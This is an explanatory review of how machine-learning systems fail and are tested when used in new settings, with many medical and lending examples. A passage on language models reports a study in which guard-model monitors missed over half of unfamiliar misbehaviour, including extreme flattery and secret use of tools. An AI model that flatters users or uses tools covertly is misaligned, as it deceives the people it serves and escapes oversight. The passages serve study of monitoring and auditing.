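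Widespread use also changes who is harmed by a failure. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. Suppose ten employers use different screening tools, each of which wrongly rejects one suitable candidate in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable candidate is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model with the same prompt, one suitable candidate in ten could be rejected everywhere. In practice their prompts would differ, and Karvonen and Marks found that even small differences can change the decisions. Fewer candidates would then be rejected by all ten employers, but a fairness test at one would be a poor guide to the other nine.

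## Can a system tell when it is outside its experience?

Nobody can test a system in every setting beforehand, so many developers hope to make it detect unfamiliar cases during use and pass them to a person. For example, a skin-diagnosis program trained only on adults would refer a child to a dermatologist instead of giving a diagnosis.

Researchers approach this question in two ways. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify inputs that are unlike the training data. Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer when its answer is likely to be wrong. These tasks differ because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one, though people often treat them as the same.

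### Four warning signals

The simplest signal is the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. The developer sets a threshold, such as 90 per cent, and the system refers every case below it. This catches an unfamiliar case only if the case happens to make the probabilities more even.

Distance methods use the network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes from an input before giving an answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new case's features are from the training average, relative to how much those features normally vary. A difference of 10 therefore counts for more in a feature that usually varies by 1 than in one that usually varies by 20. The method relies on unfamiliar cases having unusual values in the features the network has learned.

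Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task, can be a sign that a system is outside its experience. The retinal models that differed only in their random seeds agreed on ordinary test data but diverged on images from a new camera. However, models trained on the same examples may also make the same mistake, and so agree when they are wrong.

Only prediction sets come with a guaranteed error rate. The system gives a list of diagnoses, rather than just one, that should contain the true diagnosis, say, 90 per cent of the time. In conformal prediction, the usual method, the developer takes 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not used in training. Each patient's score is one minus the probability the model gave the true diagnosis. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the system then lists, for each new patient, every diagnosis with a probability of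 at least 30 per cent. A new patient from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the patient's score is 0.7 or less and the true diagnosis is on the list.

This proof requires the old and new patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, a 2026 study, shows what can happen when they are not. Four of its five models for kidney disease met the 90 per cent target on patients from the original dataset. On a second group of patients, the sets contained the correct answer only 21 to 25 per cent of the time, while picking one of the two possible answers at random would have been right half the time.

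*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee for one kind of change by giving more weight to old cases that are common in the new setting. This assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) allows each class to look somewhat different in the new setting and uses the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. This method recovered some of the lost coverage in image tests but produced longer lists.

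Even a valid guarantee applies only on average. A system whose predictions include the correct answer for 98 per cent of 800 patients and 58 per cent of another 200 meets a 90 per cent target exactly.

### A confident mistake

Suppose a program distinguishes harmless spots on the skin from dangerous ones by their width, x, in millimetres. At the hospital that supplied the training data, harmless spots are about 3 mm wide and dangerous ones about 7 mm. The program has learned this rule:

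probability of danger = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

The program gives a 3 mm spot a 2 per cent probability of being dangerous, a 5 mm spot 50 per cent and a 7 mm spot 98 per cent. At a new clinic, many patients have a harmless infection that was absent from the training data and leaves ring-shaped patches 12 mm wide. The program gives these patches a probability above 99.9999 per cent, which is higher than it gives a typical dangerous spot.

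Training for accuracy does not prevent this, because it adjusts the rule only to fit the training cases. None of those was 12 mm wide, so training did not penalise mistakes at that width. A steeper curve would fit the training cases even better and make the program still more confident about the patches.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a very common type of neural network behaves much the same way. Such a network is made up of linear functions, each covering its own region of inputs, and a single function applies far enough from the data in any one direction. The difference between the scores for two answers then almost always keeps growing, which pushes confidence towards 100 per cent. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to have low confidence far from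 the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra answer that provably comes to dominate there.

A distance method would also catch the 12 mm patches, but if the infection left patches 7 mm wide, none of these methods would flag them. The program would be 98 per cent confident, the distance from a typical dangerous spot would be zero, and every member of an ensemble with cut-offs between 4.8 and 5.2 mm would give the same answer. A doctor would notice the ring shape at once, but the program never learned to represent it because width was enough to separate the spots in training.

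### "The wrong questions"

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this weakness is built into the standard methods. A distance method measures how unusual a case's features are, and a confidence threshold measures doubt about which known label fits. Neither measures whether the case comes from a different distribution from the training data.

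In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The features that separate cats from trucks hardly separate cats from dogs, and the distance method's AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. Confidence was also an unreliable sign of familiarity. It was low for familiar photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label fitted them, and high for many unfamiliar images. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

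The obvious remedies had limits of their own:

- Larger models trained on more data did better, but even the largest could not fully separate the hardest unfamiliar images.
- Disagreement became a weaker signal as the training data grew, because more data leave less room for different models.
- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved detection of most new kinds of object. It also cut accuracy by over 10 per cent on familiar objects in altered images.
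- An extra "anything else" category worked only for things similar to its examples. When those were cups and skyscrapers, the network recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also an unreliable way to detect errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known origin of each image. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It also rejected correct answers. In one example, brightening the photographs reduced a network's accuracy from 94 to 80 per cent, so rejecting them all would discard four right answers for every wrong one.

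Concept shift is even harder to detect because the inputs can look ordinary, as with the swapped words for cats and dogs or a frail patient's normal creatinine level.

### Replies and recent results

One response is to judge each monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, rather than to look for novelty. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) includes this approach in its framework for software that helps land aircraft by camera. For the same task, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the features the model relies on are missing from its internal representation. This could catch a confident answer based on nothing relevant, but it would not catch the 7 mm patches, because they have the width the program relies on.

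Some apparent failures are also caused by errors in the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector whose AUC on scanned documents was 0.326, far worse than chance. The test had counted memos as unfamiliar, although the model had trained on them. With memos removed from the training data, the AUC rose to 0.911. But across 19 corrected settings, no detector matched a simple classifier that had seen labelled examples of the unfamiliar cases, which could usually identify them almost perfectly. The information needed to identify these cases was present, but nothing in the familiar data indicated how to find it.

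Other tests overstate how well detectors work, because developers often fit a detector using some unfamiliar images and test it on others from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, instead tested detectors on collections not used in the fitting. The table gives the AUC for their simplest detector, which needs no unfamiliar images, and for one fitted to the network's internal features.

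| Detector and test | ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted, same collection | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Fitted, new collection | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| No fitting to unfamiliar images | 0.891 | 0.808 |

On the small photographs, fitting made the detector worse at recognising anything truly new. A detector's score in its own training setting is subject to the same doubts as any other model's. Still, an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9 without any fitting is far better than chance, and such a detector could usefully flag some unfamiliar cases, though it would give little indication of the cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that detectors give overlapping scores to very different kinds of unfamiliar image, so a hospital might not be able to tell from an alarm whether the cause is a new scanner or a new disease.

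### Language models

Companies often use a second model, called a guard model, to read a language model's conversations and flag unsafe ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues trained guard models on deliberately narrow data and tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from that data, such as extreme flattery and secret use of software tools. They then added detectors of unfamiliar text, one based on distance and another on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model trained on safe conversations predicts a text. They set every threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary safe conversations.

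| Monitor | Unfamiliar misbehaviour caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0% |
| Five guard models together | 37.1% | 0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, after 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The ensemble did not help because its members gave nearly identical scores. Adding a detector to a small guard model helped at least as much as making the guard model 20 times larger. But every method caught less than 2 per cent of the insecure code, and more than half of all misbehaviour went unnoticed.

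The Swahili conversations were translations of harmless English ones, yet the distance method flagged nearly all of them. Twenty examples removed most of these false alarms without reducing detection. But the developer first has to discover that Swahili speakers are being flagged, and may have to do the same for many other languages and dialects.

Language models can also decline to answer on their own. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no known answer, lacked necessary details or rested on false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and extra training in reasoning made abstention 24 per cent worse on average, though a careful prompt helped. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal states of reasoning models often reflect that a problem has no solution even when the models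 answer it, and proposed a way to make the answers consistent with those states. These models are now more than a year old, and recognising an unanswerable question is a different task from recognising an unfamiliar patient.

### How abstention can widen a gap

Letting a model abstain usually raises its average accuracy. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can also widen the accuracy gap between the worst-served group and the rest.

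The reason is that a system can make many confident mistakes on some groups. For example, a program that looks for fluid around the lungs might rely on chest tubes, like the model for collapsed lungs. It would then label many patients who have fluid but no tube yet as healthy, with high confidence.

| | 900 other patients | 100 patients with fluid and no tube |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 750 | 15 |
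| Right but unsure | 90 | 25 |
| Wrong but unsure | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong and confident | 20 | 40 |
| Accuracy if the program always answers | 93% | 40% |
| Accuracy if it abstains when unsure | 97% | 27% |
| Share of patients referred | 14% | 45% |

Overall accuracy rises from 88 to 93 per cent, but for the untreated patients abstention removes more right answers than wrong ones, which a hospital that looked only at the average would miss.

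Jones and colleagues describe this with a margin, m, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the model answers only if m is at least τ or at most −τ, so

accuracy = P(m ≥ τ) ÷ (P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ))

If a group's margins follow a bell curve or one of many other symmetric shapes, raising the threshold provably increases accuracy for a group that starts above 50 per cent and reduces it for one that starts below.

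In their experiments on a task about hair colour, the model became steadily less accurate for the worst-served group as it abstained more often. On real chest X-rays, accuracy for patients with fluid but no tube or other device rose slightly and then fell as abstention increased. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy for every group, but unequally. It rose from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next worst.

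The researchers chose all five datasets because models were known to learn misleading features from them, so the results do not show how common the problem is. Abstention improved accuracy for every group when the researchers first trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups, but this remedy requires training data labelled by group.

### Who gets referred

A model could be equally accurate for every group on the cases it answers, yet answer far fewer cases from one group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) therefore measures, for each group, both the share of cases a model answers and its error rate on them.

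*FairOD* (2020) points out that software designed to find unusual records tends to flag members of minorities, because they are by definition less common in the data. In one collection of faces discussed in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), many of the images flagged as outliers were of African Americans, who made up less than 15 per cent of the collection. Images of people in unusual hats were also flagged.

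*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that a system abstain only when there is enough evidence to reject both a consistent yes and a consistent no for a subgroup. The system then does not abstain on a group merely because it is small, but members of small groups may receive answers based on very little data.

Referral rates are sometimes similar across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a model that predicted pupils' answers to mathematics questions abstained in 19 to 22 per cent of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. It abstained more often for older pupils (22 to 29 per cent) than for younger ones (15 to 18 per cent), probably because older pupils get harder questions.

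Prediction sets, which list possible answers, raise a similar difficulty. To include the correct answer equally often for every group, a system has to give longer sets for people who are harder to classify, and longer sets are less useful to the person making the decision. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with human participants in which sets with equal coverage across groups led to more unequal decisions than sets with only an overall coverage guarantee. Making the sets equally long across groups reduced the inequality.

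### What a referral costs

Referring a patient to a skilled specialist who is free that afternoon may be better than giving an automatic answer. But in the Thai clinics, when the system could not assess a dim photograph, a referral might mean that the patient lost a day's wages.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines the case of a lender. Applicants from groups with sparse credit records are more likely to receive uncertain predictions. They wait longer for a manual review, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. Two equally reliable borrowers can go through different procedures because the lender has less data on people like one of them. The same person can also face these disadvantages repeatedly, since whatever made the first application unfamiliar will usually still apply at the next bank.

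Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a rule could be indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. A rule that applies to everybody can still be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They think a lender would face less legal risk if it showed staff the uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag, because every applicant would then go through the same process. They are less sure that this would improve decisions. In research they cite, most of the decisions lenders made when they overrode a model were either no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

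Staff may also treat an abstention as information about the case. In a study of clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from bad advice but led clinicians to miss more true cases. They missed more because of how they responded to being told that the system had withheld its answer. Someone reviewing a referred case may therefore judge it differently than they would if they had never heard of the system.

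*Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that a dishonest lender could misuse abstention by altering a model to appear unsure about applicants the lender wants to avoid, then blaming the delays on uncertainty. It also gives auditors a way to detect this by checking whether the model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, without requiring the lender to reveal the model.

An honest lender can use referrals for exploration, by approving some of the referred applicants so that later applicants like them look less unfamiliar.

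## How can one find out whether a system will work fairly in a new place?

Warning signals work only once a system is in use, and they miss many errors. A hospital considering a system can look for problems earlier. It can compare its patients and practices with those in the original setting, recalculate existing test results for its own mix of patients, test the system on its past records, run it silently beside normal care, and then let a few staff use it. Each check is generally slower and more expensive than the one before, but depends less on assumptions about how the two places resemble each other.

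### Comparing the settings

Patients often differ even between hospitals that treat the same disease. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At the nine largest centres, patients' average age ranged from 43 to 56. The tumour was malignant in 26 per cent of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10 per cent elsewhere. Every model in the study had a higher AUC at the cancer centres.

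Differences in how staff record information are harder to see. In another study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20 per cent, depending on the clinician. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Anyone who compared only the figures might have concluded that the patients differed.

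A comparison can also miss the difference that matters. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary system that predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. It works well at hospital A, a large specialist centre, but badly at hospital B, a rural hospital, because only hospital A has a programme to control the use of antibiotics. Comparing the patients' ages and diagnoses would not reveal this difference.

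Futoma and colleagues suggest asking whether a system is right for the right reasons. In one well-known dataset, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it, because they received more intensive care. A model that learned to rate them as low-risk would be accurate on that dataset but dangerous at a hospital that did not give them the extra care.

A buyer of a general-purpose model may not be able to find out what the old setting was. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published test results. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model and test, the report left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a parameter that controls how the model generates text. When several organisations published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent about half the time.

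### Reweighting old results

If the two places differ only in their mix of patients, a hospital can estimate a model's performance without any new diagnoses. It takes the results from the old setting and counts each case more or less heavily, depending on how common such cases are in the new one:

error in the new setting = average over old cases of w(x) × error on x

w(x) = P_new(x) ÷ P_old(x)

Suppose a model is wrong about 5 per cent of patients under 60 and 15 per cent of older ones. At the old hospital, 20 per cent of patients are over 60, so the overall error rate is 7 per cent. At the new hospital, 60 per cent are over 60. To estimate the error rate there, one can count each older patient in the old results three times (60 ÷ 20) and each younger one as half a patient (40 ÷ 80), which gives 11 per cent.

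Real records contain far more than one feature, so nobody can simply look up these probabilities. In *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) instead train a second model to estimate how likely a record is to have come from each setting. With equal numbers of records from both hospitals, 75 per cent of the patients over 60 would come from the new one, so the odds are three to one and these patients need a weight of three.

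A difference between the settings matters for this calculation only if it involves a feature associated with larger or smaller errors, as age is here. Steingrimsson and colleagues call such a feature a "prediction error modifier". If the model were equally accurate for men and women of the same age, a different ratio of men to women would not by itself change its error rate.

The method can be used even if the model is poor, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that inputs relate to outcomes in the same way in both places, meaning there is no concept shift. The second, called positivity, is that every kind of patient in the new setting can also occur in the old one.

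Positivity fails if the old hospital treated no children. Calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no old results to apply it to. Suppose the new clinic's patients are 10 per cent children, 35 per cent younger adults and 55 per cent over 60. With error rates of 5 per cent for younger adults and 15 per cent for the over-60s, adults contribute 10 percentage points to the overall error rate (0.35 × 5 + 0.55 × 15). The total could be anything from 10 to 20 per cent, depending on how the model does with children. A probability close to zero also makes the estimate unreliable. If the old results include two patients over 90 among 1,000, and one in ten of the new patients is that old, each of those two people counts 50 times.

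*Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews the usual ways to handle a group missing from the data, such as the children here. An analyst can leave the children out, but then the estimate no longer covers all the clinic's patients. The analyst can instead ignore age, but that is safe only if age hardly matters, which nobody has tested for children. The paper proposes filling the gap with a simulation, but the simulation's assumptions about children have to come from outside the data.

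A fairness check has to repeat the calculation for each group, and its assumptions can hold for one group but fail for another. For example, reweighting by age and creatinine level would not correct a model's errors on frail patients if the original patients of the same age and creatinine level had more muscle.

### Diagrams of what differs

Reweighting by the wrong feature can make an estimate worse. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a method for working out which features to adjust for. They ask when a result is "transportable", meaning that researchers can calculate it for a new population by combining an experiment in the old population with observations in the new one.

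In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

where the sum runs over every age z. The star marks New York, and do(x) means that researchers assigned the treatment instead of observing who chose it. If 80 per cent of treated people under 50 recover and 50 per cent of older ones do, a city where 70 per cent are under 50 has a recovery rate of 71 per cent. In a city where 40 per cent are, it is 62 per cent.

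Now suppose the researchers didn't record age but recorded people's language skills, which vary with age and have no effect on recovery. The skills differ between the cities. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier, the result applies to New York without adjustment. The recorded data could be identical in both cases.

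Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in a selection diagram. Arrows run from each factor to whatever it influences, and a square points to every factor that may arise differently in the two places. The square points to age in the first case and to language skills in the last. No square points to recovery, because people of the same age are assumed to respond alike. Researchers can then apply algebraic rules to the diagram to find out whether the result carries over and, if so, by which formula.

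A diagram for an X-ray system might have arrows from the disease and the scanner to the image. If the only square points to the disease, the change is label shift, so sensitivity and specificity carry over but the positive predictive value does not. If a square points to the scanner, neither sensitivity nor specificity can be assumed to carry over without further evidence.

The obvious objection is the extrapolator's circle again: whoever draws the diagram must already know what differs between the two places, which is the question in dispute. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that their method requires a lot of knowledge, and their own example shows that data may not settle which diagram is right. A cautious person could mark every part of the diagram with a square, but then no findings could be carried over to the new place.

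They reply that any transfer of results rests on such assumptions, whether or not anyone writes them down. They also remark that researchers prefer to list threats to their conclusions publicly but keep their assumptions private. This is a good reason to draw the diagram. A radiographer who knows that the new clinic's scanner is 15 years old can object that a square is missing, which she could hardly do if she were shown only an AUC. The diagram then shows what the clinic still has to check.

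### How many patients a local test needs

A test on the clinic's own records avoids most of these assumptions, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend one before any hospital starts using a model. The difficulty is finding enough patients. The number of true cases needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95 per cent confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

For a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or 139 true cases. If 2 per cent of people have the condition, finding 139 cases means testing about 6,950 people. A fairness check needs that many people in each group, and more to measure the gap between groups, because both groups' estimates are uncertain.

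| Aim | True cases per group | People per group if 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to within 5 points | 139 | 6,950 |
| Gap between two groups to within 5 points | 277 | 13,850 |
| Sensitivity to within 2 points | 865 | 43,250 |

A clinic that sees 2,000 members of a group each year would take three and a half years to see the roughly 7,000 needed for the first line of the table, and by then the model or the patients may have changed. A hospital where the group makes up 2 per cent of patients would need records of about 350,000 people. One of the American hospitals that Tan and colleagues studied had 2,529 intensive-care records, of which 42 were of Black patients and 3 of Asian patients. Even if all 42 Black patients had the condition, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points.

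Clinics can save work by looking up patients with a known diagnosis instead of testing everyone. They still have to wait for those cases to occur, and the records leave out anyone whose illness doctors missed.

When there are few cases, an apparent gap between groups may be due to chance. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule based on the size of the gap, its uncertainty and the number of cases in the smaller group. In 38 audits based on standard datasets, their rule recommended a correction in 8 and more data in 20, whereas a rule based only on the size of the gap would have recommended a correction in 32. In simulations, their rule reduced false alarms from 37 to 4 per cent and missed biases from 16 to 5 per cent.

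The rule did worst when real bias was very rare, because evidence then accumulates slowly and following the rule means waiting for more. Small minorities face a similar delay. Collecting more data is sensible before a system goes into use, but afterwards it leaves the people with the fewest records exposed to possible harm for longest. Fan and Wang accept that rare but serious harms may justify precaution, or seeking out more members of the group.

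### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a system makes predictions about current patients, but the people treating them don't see the predictions, so the predictions cannot influence the outcome. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. Unlike a test on old records, a silent trial uses data in the form in which they arrive.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model they built at a children's hospital in Toronto to judge from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. On held-back images, its AUC was 0.90. A silent trial at the same hospital revealed an AUC of 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney.

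The model did poorly on the new images mainly because they were PNG files, while the original images were JPEGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining on both sets, it was 0.91 in a second silent trial. The new patients were also younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. Both differences were plausible causes, but adding age and side to the model had raised the AUC only to 0.51, so comparing the patients alone would have led the team to the wrong fix.

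Kwong and colleagues then compared groups, found a sensitivity above 90 per cent in every group they could assess, and concluded that the model was safe and useful for all of them. The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. The second trial included only six blocked kidneys in girls, and the model flagged all six. A model with a true sensitivity of 70 per cent for girls would still flag all six about one time in eight.

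Hospitals also use silent trials to adjust a system before staff rely on it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial whose results helped to determine the system's settings. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found large differences in how teams run silent trials and no clear guidance on how they should. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the kidney study, would like to make such trials mandatory, according to mivision, a magazine for eye-care professionals.

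### Starting small

A silent trial cannot show what staff will do with a warning. They might ignore correct alarms about older patients because so many earlier ones were false, or trust the system too much when it clears a patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 article on choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, therefore recommends a small study with clinicians after the silent trial, followed by a randomised trial in which some patients receive AI-assisted care and others receive ordinary care.

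A randomised trial gives the best evidence that a system helps people on average, but a trial of the usual size is too small to measure well how the benefit differs between groups. To estimate the difference between two equally large groups as precisely as the overall benefit, researchers need about four times as many patients, or about eleven times as many if one group makes up only a tenth of the patients.

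A trial also tests one version of a system with one set of users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating a single study as evidence about AI in general. The warning matters most for general-purpose models, which a company may replace halfway through the trial.

### Monitoring

A system that passes all these checks can still become inaccurate. Researchers followed the predictions of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, for more than 317,000 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6 per cent of patients would die, and 4.1 per cent did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6 per cent, but only 2.8 per cent died. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the AUC showed no steady decline over the same period. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed that the predicted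 death rate had risen to almost three times the actual rate.

Fairness should be monitored separately from overall accuracy, because a gap between groups can widen while accuracy stays the same. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a monitor that allows a gap of up to 11 percentage points between groups in the share of people flagged. At each check, the monitor adds any excess to a running total, and it raises an alarm when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 15 points adds 4 each time, so it sets off the alarm at the third check. The monitor detected several simulated declines within eight checks. Because Narla chose the size of those declines, the test shows how the monitor behaves but doesn't measure how often systems become unfair.

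The share of people the system flags is easy to monitor because it requires no diagnoses. But that share can change for a good reason, such as an outbreak in one group, and it can stay the same while the system misses more and more sick people.

Monitoring outcomes can mislead when a system's predictions help prevent the outcomes being monitored. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40 per cent risk of a complication. Doctors treat them all, and only 20 have the complication. The model's estimate now appears to be twice the true risk. If an engineer "corrects" the model, the next 100 such patients will get a score of 20 per cent and may go untreated. Van Calster and colleagues call this problem particularly difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

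There is also little evidence about what hospitals do in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI after its release, found many calls for clear ownership and reporting but few direct studies of how organisations monitor, change or retire their models.

### Repairing a model locally

If a check reveals a problem, the easiest fix is often recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match local outcomes without retraining it. EuroSCORE's ranking of patients was still useful, so lowering its probabilities would have removed most of the error.

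Recalibrating a model on everyone together can make its predictions less accurate for a minority. Suppose a model gives all of a clinic's 1,000 patients a 30 per cent risk. The true risk is 10 per cent for 900 of them and 30 per cent for the other 100. Overall, 120 patients fall ill, so recalibration lowers every prediction to 12 per cent. The predictions are now nearly right for the majority but far too low for the minority, for whom they used to be correct.

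Tan and colleagues added patients from other hospitals to a model's training data, in experiments that also included recalibration on 200 further records. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added data.

| Patients | Recalibrated | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
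| Black | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |

With recalibration, even the worst addition helped white patients, who were the majority at most of the hospitals. For the other two groups, recalibration made the worst result worse. One likely reason is that a sample of 200 contains few members of the smaller groups. The best results were good for all three groups, but a hospital can identify the best addition for a group only by testing on enough patients from that group.

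Another common repair is to set a separate threshold for each group. Narla tested one such method in eight evaluations, in areas such as bail, lending and law school admissions, with two or three models in each. The method narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points.

Where the gaps were large, most of the failures came from tiny groups. In the criminal justice data, for example, the test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the method succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases. It also succeeded in the remaining case once the thresholds came from data the model had not trained on. This is fair evidence that the method can reduce large gaps between groups that are big enough to measure, but it doesn't show whether the method works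 for the smaller groups that were left out.

A fairness correction can also make treatment more equal but leave every group worse off. One lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income band as for those in the highest. After a fairness correction, the ratio was close to 1, but the model predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every band, up from less than 4 per cent overall. The true default rate was 20 per cent. Part of the rise came from choosing the thresholds to maximise a different measure, and Narla did not separate this effect from that of the fairness correction.

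### Should a system work everywhere or only here?

Researchers disagree about what this testing is for. Futoma and colleagues think that medicine has put too much weight on whether a system works elsewhere. In their example, a system prevents outbreaks at hospital A but fails at hospital B, which is no reason for A to stop using it. They also argue that local habits carry information, so a model that ignores them in order to work everywhere may be mediocre everywhere. Hospital B can still use the lessons A learned about preparing data and building and monitoring a model.

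Some later evidence supports Futoma and colleagues. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a 2026 study of intensive care, found that simple models trained only on a hospital's own data often did better than complex models trained elsewhere. Futoma and colleagues do acknowledge that models for some tasks, such as reading retinal photographs, may transfer well, and that research into the causes of a disease should not depend on one hospital's habits.

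Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is valid everywhere, because patients, measurements and practices vary and change, but they respond by calling for many more outside tests to find out how much a model's performance varies. One model for predicting deaths from Covid-19 had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. In a new place, its AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the number of deaths could be anywhere from a quarter of what the model predicted to nearly double. A single successful test would not have revealed this variation, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may mistake the word "validated" for a sign of approval.

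Outside tests also help expose shortcuts, which a hospital may never notice in a model it builds or tunes itself. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that had an AUC of 0.78 on held-back images. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, pain and other respects, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance.

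A doctor probably marks an order as urgent because a fracture seems likely, so a model that relies on urgency repeats the doctor's own suspicion as if it were independent evidence. A model that relies on the scanner would fail without warning when the hospital bought a new one. Futoma and colleagues could reply that the scanner and the urgency are exactly the kind of local information that makes a model accurate. However, accuracy in one hospital does not show whether the system is right for the right reasons, which is the question they ask and the right one here.

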